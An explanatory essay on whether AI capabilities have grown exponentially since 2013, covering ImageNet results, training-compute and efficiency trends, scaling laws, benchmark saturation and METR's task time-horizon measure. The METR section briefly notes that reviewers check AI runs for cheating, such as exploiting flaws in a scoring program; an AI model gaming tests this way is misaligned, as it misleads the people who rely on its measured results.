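# Has AI improved exponentially since 2013, and how far ahead can the trend be trusted?

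## What it means to say that AI improves exponentially

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s. Many people who build or follow it call the improvement exponential, meaning that it multiplies over time rather than adds, and they forecast by extending the curve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a typical forecast of this kind in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years. He granted that the continuation is uncertain but credited the trend with "a decade-long track record". Even if he is right about that record, the forecast could still fail.

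### Why the story starts in 2012 and 2013

Most accounts of AI's improvement begin with the ImageNet competition, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, and competing programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Each program could name five categories per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

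In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting internal numbers, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million of these numbers and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Many tables give 16.4%, the result without extra training pictures from outside the contest.) Nobody had entered a deep learning system, meaning a neural network with many layers, in 2010 or 2011. By 2014 nearly every entry was one, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

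The AlexNet paper also comes close to a forecast when it says that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". A GPU is the kind of chip used in graphics cards. Much of the later argument for extrapolation follows the same reasoning, that results will keep improving if chips keep getting faster and datasets keep getting bigger.

AlexNet learned from pictures labelled with the right answers. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind showed that a similar network could learn by trial and error. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their network the screen image of an Atari game console, the score and the list of possible moves, but not the rules. They used the same design and settings for seven games. The network beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.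 People date a general trend from these years, rather than one limited to image recognition, because the same broad approach had worked on two quite different problems. By 2020, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, researchers had a system that succeeded at 57 Atari games.

Starting the trend in 2013 is still a slightly awkward choice because it leaves out the jump from AlexNet, which puts a break in a trend line that begins in 2010.

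### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in equal stretches of time. In symbols,

y = y0 · 2^(t/d),

where y0 is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, a quantity grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, offers two shortcuts: something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and ten doublings make about a thousandfold increase.

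Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides of the formula gives

log2(y) = log2(y0) + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why charts of AI progress so often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth looks straight on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Three other shapes compete with the exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so every doubling takes longer than the one before. In superexponential growth the doubling time itself gets shorter, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upward. A logistic curve, or S-curve, follows

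y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is a ceiling, r sets the pace and m is the midpoint, the moment when y reaches half the ceiling. Well before the midpoint the curve is almost exactly exponential. Then it straightens, and then it levels off.

The table compares four invented examples that start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first year. In the superexponential column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

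| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | about 39,700 | 72 |

After three years the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 7%, which noisy measurements would easily hide. After eight years they differ by a factor of three and a half, and the superexponential column has left both far behind. (It would pass infinity in year ten, so no real quantity can follow it for good.)

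In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that AI progress could plausibly be logistic instead. They fitted a logistic curve to measurements that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had read as exponential. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. They concede that the data alone cannot settle which reading is right. They also show that several logistic curves multiplied together can look like an exponential, as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one flattens. So past progress can look exponential even if future progress depends on somebody finding the next breakthrough.

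Growth is exponential in the strict sense when it compounds steadily, so that its doubling time stays constant. People often use the word loosely to mean "fast and getting faster", but a shrinking doubling time departs from the strict sense just as much as a growing one does. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) that the length of the coding and cybersecurity tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The growth factor per year therefore rose from about 3.3 to 8, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a change of slope between two straight lines. Although AI improved impressively, this is poor evidence of steady compounding, and anyone who had extrapolated the earlier trend would have forecast too little progress. One change of slope doesn't make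 the growth superexponential either, because for that the doubling time would have to keep shrinking.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

Most of the evidence about ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Charts of progress usually follow the frontier, the best result any system had reached by a given date. In the 2014 contest on ImageNet, the classic benchmark, a network called GoogLeNet had an error of 6.7% and another, VGG, had 7.3%, so the frontier stood at 6.7%. The frontier can never get worse. It improves when someone releases a better system and stays flat in between, so a flat stretch of a few months may just be a gap between releases. It also tends to overstate ability a little, because the best of many noisy results is often partly luck.

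A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that the scores can no longer distinguish them. This can happen years after the systems surpass people. By 2015 the winning ImageNet error was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, but the benchmark remained useful for comparing systems for two more years. In 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

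In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is among language-model benchmarks. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected measurement error. On 29 of them, the gap was small enough for them to call saturation high or very high. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were already saturated. The index counts close scores as saturation even when the scores are mediocre, so some of these benchmarks may instead show what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Even allowing for this, few tests stay useful for long, so a record from 2013 to the present has to combine a sequence of many short-lived tests.

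Percentage scores also cannot keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. Ge and colleagues mention this defect when describing METR's reasons for a new measure. A chart of test percentages will eventually flatten even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, so the flattening alone doesn't show a slowdown.

### Log-odds

A partial remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

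log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

On the log-odds scale, two rises in a test score are equal if they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds from 2:98 to 4:96, multiplying them by about 2.04. The same factor takes a score of 10% to about 18.5%, so a rise of two percentage points here equals one of more than eight. A rise from 96% to 98% is also the same size, because halving the failure rate from 4% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 2.04.

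ImageNet shows how much this changes the picture.

| Year | Winning error | Accuracy | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.93 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.63 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.63 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 3.30 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 3.77 |

In accuracy, progress appears to die away: almost ten points between 2012 and 2014, little more than one between 2015 and 2017. In log-odds it is fastest between 2014 and 2015 and slows only after that. The error rate, for its part, halved about every 23 months on average, so somebody could fairly call it an exponential decline. All three descriptions fit the same five contests. (The comparison is a little rough before 2012, because the organisers changed some of the categories, as they note in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).)

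Log-odds stretch both ends of the percentage scale, which also magnifies the noise there. On a 50-question test, for example, a rise from 2% to 4% is only one more correct answer. A steady rise in log-odds is an S-shaped logistic curve in percentages, so using log-odds assumes that the S-shape comes from the test and that the straight line represents progress. This assumption is often sensible, but it may not always hold.

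### Inputs, measured ability and effects

"AI is improving exponentially" can mean that AI's inputs, its measured ability, or its effects on the world are growing exponentially. People often switch between these meanings.

Inputs are the easiest to check because computing power comes in countable units. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computation used to train AI models grows more than fourfold a year, doubling in just under six months. But exponential growth in inputs does not imply exponential growth in ability. 80,000 Hours also observes that each tenfold increase in training computation has historically brought "a steady gain" on many tests. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of ability, exponential growth in computation produces only linear growth in ability over time.

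How much AI has improved depends on how ability is measured. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, and conclude that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". Doubling every seven months does multiply task length by about 3.3 each year (2^(12/7)), but treating this as a tripling of capability assumes that ability has a natural unit in which "three times" means something. O'Neill and colleagues themselves caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

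AI's economic effects come later than its gains in capability and follow a separate path. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. Large firms need legal review and security permissions before they use a tool that a start-up can adopt quickly. Amodei also said that his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of lines of code had come true at Anthropic and some other places. But he called this "a very weak criterion", far short of doing 90% of a software engineer's work, and Patel asked where all the new software was.

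### Extending the line

Some of the most direct arguments for extrapolating come from people who build AI systems. On 27 September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher formerly at DeepMind, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, an essay answering commentators who thought progress was slowing. He extended trends in measured ability without assuming any new breakthrough. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* lists his predictions: models that work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, at least one model that matches human experts across several industries before the end of 2026, and models that frequently surpass experts on many tasks by 2027.

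An Anthropic employee wrote the essay and has an interest in its conclusion, but the essay gives dates, so anyone can check it. It also goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Matching experts on test tasks from several industries is measured ability, while doing the experts' jobs would be an effect, and readers can easily confuse the two.

The eight-hour prediction involves two lengths of time that are easy to confuse. Its lead time, or how far ahead it was made, was about nine months. The eight hours are a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Lead time and time horizon can vary independently, so a forecast made three months ahead could be for a time horizon of ten minutes or a week.

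Simple arithmetic suggests that a forecast for three months ahead deserves more trust than one for eighteen, because an error in the assumed doubling time compounds. Suppose a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months and the true figure turns out to be four. After three months the real value is 25% above the forecast, and after eighteen months it is 3.8 times the forecast.

Yet a short lead time has its own problems. At a doubling time of seven months, three months of growth is only about 35%, and measurement error or the timing of a single release can have a larger effect than that. Ge and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they published their logistic curve. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*.

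## Computing power, efficiency and test records since 2012

Checking whether AI has improved exponentially requires a quantity that researchers can count the same way for systems from 2012 and 2026. The best candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It means the same thing for an image classifier as for a chatbot, and outsiders can often estimate it from a published description of the system.

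### Training compute

The best-known early estimate of training compute is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The company's analysts counted operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the length of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. The two methods nearly agree for AlexNet, at around 5 × 10^17 operations. The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with roughly every two years before 2012.

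The 3.4-month trend had more or less stopped for the very largest training runs by the time OpenAI warned against being confident that it would end soon. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a count by the researcher Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, GPT-3 would have needed several hundred times as much.

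Sevilla and colleagues redid the estimate with 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. For 2012 to 2022 they found a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.7. Starting from 2010 barely changed the result, to 5.6 months, but cutting the data off at the end of 2017 shortened it to 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for the period it covered, but growth in that period was unusually fast.

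Sevilla and colleagues favour the explanation that a few companies began in late 2015 to use 10 to 100 times more compute on single systems than anyone else, which makes a single trend line through all systems up to 2017 too steep. Among these very large systems alone, compute doubled only every 9.9 months. But this estimate rests on 16 systems, which they picked by eye before choosing a numerical cut-off to match, and they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. This makes forecasting harder, because the systems most likely to advance the frontier are also the ones with the least data.

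Later figures look steadier. *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold a year is a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold a year for notable models of every kind since 2010. Comparing just two systems gives a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a billion times as many as AlexNet. That is 30 doublings in a little under 13 years, or one about every five months.

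Over the long run, training compute has grown about as exponentially as anything in the history of AI. Most of the growth came from spending more money. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Together, these increase training compute a little over fivefold a year.

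Budgets cannot grow like this for very long. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post from about 2020, argued that if OpenAI's faster trend continued without better hardware, a single training run in 2025 would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The present trend would reach such costs later: if a run costs $10 billion and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run five years later would cost about $5 trillion. 80,000 Hours expects that spending on compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

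### The supply of chips

Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has slowed since 2023. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still exponential, doubling every nine months. But extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have given a forecast of 36-fold growth, while the later rate gives about sixfold.

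Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing but calls them statistically insignificant. They may reflect only a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia, the largest supplier, had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 doesn't contradict the newer one, because it measures total capacity and includes the boom year.

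| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 2012–2018 | about 11-fold | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| Training compute, all notable systems | 2012–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, very large systems only | late 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
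| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | 4.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Epoch AI |

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips that one such run occupies doubles every year. A run that occupied 1% would occupy 32% five years later. So far the leading companies have sustained this growth by adding computing power faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Companies can also train for longer. But if chip supply keeps growing at the same rate, growth in the largest training runs must eventually slow towards that rate.

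Counting chips misses some of the growth in AI, because the amount of AI that a unit of compute can run is not fixed. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. These figures concern running models rather than training them.

### Getting more out of each operation

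Researchers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published image-recognition networks, mostly from open-source code. They recorded how many operations each needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in density about every two years, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

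The factor of 44 is a rough estimate. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after about two thirds of its training, and if its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a factor of 30. A smoother training schedule for the later networks often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. But a higher accuracy target gave nearly the same halving time, 17 months. Machine translation improved much faster, with a 61-fold saving in computation in three years.

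The saving may also understate or overstate progress in general. Hernandez and Brown think it understates progress, because the measurement begins only once some system has reached the target. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, but it could have been enormous. A commenter under *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* argued that the saving overstates progress, because doing a solved task with less compute is much easier than solving the next one, and tricks that work on one set of photographs may not carry over to others. Both objections are sound, but we can't determine from the data which matters more.

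*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to the compute needed falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A later Epoch AI summary uses a factor of three a year, which is near the middle of that range.

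Ho and colleagues' statistical model assumes that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate. They compared about 90 versions of it, and some that allowed the benefit of scale to change were almost as good at predicting held-out data. So a steady exponential is not the only pattern that fits the record.

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain over the period at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace it to individual inventions. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they didn't test might contribute another factor of ten, which would still leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

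They found much of it by varying the size of the models. Most language models before 2017 used the LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time. Nearly all current ones use the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with each other. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77 times at the scale of 2017's training runs. In their reconstruction, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

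Their models were tiny, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so the large factors are themselves extrapolations. But if those factors are roughly right, the smooth efficiency trend came mainly from two changes whose value rose as companies bought more compute. This matters when people multiply the two trends, as 80,000 Hours does when it combines fourfold growth in compute with threefold growth in efficiency to get a twelvefold yearly rise in "effective" compute. If part of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute, slower growth in compute would also slow the efficiency gains.

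### Scaling laws

The link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" is a number for how badly it predicts. Over many orders of magnitude, the loss falls roughly as a power of the compute C:

loss = a · C^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. With ten times the compute, the loss changes by a factor of

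10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

so it drops by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. A hundredfold increase brings the loss to 79% of its starting value and a thousandfold increase to 71%. To halve it, compute must grow by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2, and the solution is k = 2^20, about a million.

If compute doubles at regular intervals, the loss shrinks exponentially, but halving it takes 20 doublings. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months, that is 104 months, or nearly nine years. If efficiency also triples each year, the time falls to about five years. Exponential growth in inputs can therefore produce steady but modest gains. If inputs grew only linearly, the gains would soon become hard to see.

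A fuller version of the law, which Ho and colleagues take from earlier work by Hoffmann and others, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Gundlach and colleagues put E at 1.9 for their data. A model with a loss of 2.9 can therefore reduce it by at most 1.0. If the 11% reduction applies to that part, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%.

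These figures don't measure how useful a 4% gain is. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI started with a coding model that could solve only simple problems, then trained an improved version with 100,000 times more compute that solved progressively harder ones. The scaling law predicts the loss well, but not which problems become solvable or when.

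Scaling laws can also be wrong outside the range of the data they were fitted to. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, working with fairly small models, recommended spending most additional compute on larger models rather than on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two methods perform about equally well within the range Kaplan's group tested and differ only at larger scales. Ho and colleagues calculate that Hoffmann's method reduces the compute needed for large models by a factor of two to four.

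### ImageNet's halving time, and faster tests

The ImageNet contest offers one of the cleanest long records of AI ability. Between 2012 and 2017 the winning error rate fell by a factor of 7.3. That is 2.87 halvings in 60 months, or one about every 21 months, compared with one every 23 months over the whole contest from 2010. The pace varied a good deal, however.

| Period | Winning error | Halving time |
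|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 16.4% to 6.7% | 19 months |
| 2014–2015 | 6.7% to 3.57% | 13 months |
| 2015–2017 | 3.57% to 2.25% | 36 months |
| 2012–2017 | 16.4% to 2.25% | 21 months |

The halving time had shortened by 2015 but nearly tripled over the next two years, so an observer in 2015 might have announced superexponential progress too soon.

The series ends in 2017, when the contest was retired, but it could not have stayed useful for much longer. If the error had kept halving every 21 months, it would have reached about 0.06% by late 2026, or roughly one photograph in 1,600. Even a perfect system would have scored worse than that, because the people who labelled the photographs made mistakes. Another commenter under *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cited a 2020 paper, *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and noted that the best models were by then more accurate than the labels.

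AI has tended to reach human level faster on newer tests. Hernandez and Brown count 15 years for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), seven years for ImageNet and nine months for GLUE (a set of language tasks).

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was designed to stay difficult for a long time. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The speed surprised forecasters too. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar environments that people can solve. Frontier models scored under 1% at its launch in March 2026. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up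 and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The difference of about 30 points comes from the software around the model.

Scores on Tier 4 rose by about 6.6 in log-odds over 14 months. ImageNet's winners gained 2.1 in five years, so Tier 4 scores rose about thirteen times as fast. But the speed of a score depends on how widely the problems differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that AI improved thirteen times as fast. A small gain in ability can take a system from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them if they are about equally hard, but the same gain moves the score only slightly if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

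A test score with a maximum has to end in an S-curve. A test might have a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If a system's ability rises by the same amount every month, its score will rise slowly while it solves the easy problems, quickly when it reaches the medium ones, and slowly again as it approaches 100%. A system whose ability grew exponentially would also trace an S, but a more lopsided one.

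Once a test is saturated, its makers move on to a harder one. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI has moved on to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems, and in September 2026 it listed six of them as solved by AI. Scores on the new collection start low, even though the systems are better than ever.

### No measure of ability runs from 2013 to 2026

The text-prediction data that Ho and colleagues assembled is the closest thing to a continuous record of AI ability. It covers eleven years but ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article is very different from doing useful work. The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, and FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about a year or less.

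Joining two tests into one series requires systems that took both, so that the difference in their scores on one test can calibrate the other. This works reasonably well for language models from neighbouring years, and the Epoch Capabilities Index does it systematically. The method cannot extend back to AlexNet in 2012, which could sort photographs but not attempt a mathematics problem. Testing a current image-reading model on ImageNet would mostly reveal mistakes in the test's labels. Neither test can measure how many times better the newer system is.

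The claim that AI has improved exponentially since 2013 rests on two kinds of evidence. The growth of inputs is well documented for the whole period, with training compute doubling about every six months. The growth of ability is documented in a series of test records, each covering a short period and using its own scale, so the shape of the combined curve depends on how one joins them.

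## Experiments that measure AI by the length of tasks it completes

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI by how long a skilled person needs to finish the tasks it completes. In principle, this avoids the separate scales and ceilings of ordinary tests, because every task is graded in the same unit and someone can always write a longer one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure as the 50% time horizon. It covers both very weak and very strong systems, but the series goes back only to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so it leaves out the first six years after 2013.

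METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, explains why task length seemed a good measure. AI agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step of a task but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. On METR's tasks, the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### How METR arrives at a number

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives examples ranging from looking up a fact to writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

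METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, where the ordinary average would be 70. A typical task has about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

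Next the AI attempts the same tasks. A language model can't run commands by itself, so METR connects it to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. After adjusting the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, METR runs the AI six times on each task in the main set. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and sometimes much longer, so a result can appear well after the model is released.

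METR now has a pile of successes and failures for tasks of different lengths. It fits a logistic curve to them:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log2(t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI. The left side is the log-odds of success. The formula therefore assumes that every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, β. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, where the log-odds are zero:

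t50 = 2^(α/β).

(This logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes nothing about whether progress levels off over the years, which is a separate question about a different curve.)

### One reading, worked through

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures reported on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length.

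A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. From 25 minutes to 137 minutes is log2(137/25) = 2.45 doublings. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.386 over 2.45 doublings, which gives

β = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565,

α = 0.565 · log2(137) ≈ 4.01.

Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.565), or about 0.57. The formula gives a predicted success rate for any task length.

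| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. It has about a one-in-four chance on a task that takes a person a full working day, and its 80% horizon is less than a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends closely match.

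A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks, so the number of tasks limits the method's precision.

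### What METR says a time horizon does not mean

METR says that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can work on its own. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

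The figure also applies only to the kinds of task in the set. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but quite different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The measure may not work at all in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time humans take was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos.

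METR also gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a task that takes them eight hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the project. The tasks come from a few technical fields. They are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work by METR found that agents' performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

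METR's chart also leaves out some frontier models. In 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a reading. A flat stretch on the chart may therefore mean only that METR had not yet tested newer models.

### Three doubling times from one revision

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. An exponential fitted the points much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. METR considers an S-curve a poor choice too, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in early data would produce wildly different ceilings. (Ge and colleagues, who fitted one anyway, disagree.)

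METR revised the measure in January 2026 and described the changes in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, bringing the set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again and recalculated the doubling time from three starting dates.

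| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure barely changed, partly because METR kept the old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR rounds the figure from 196 days up to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Both later figures dropped by about a fifth.

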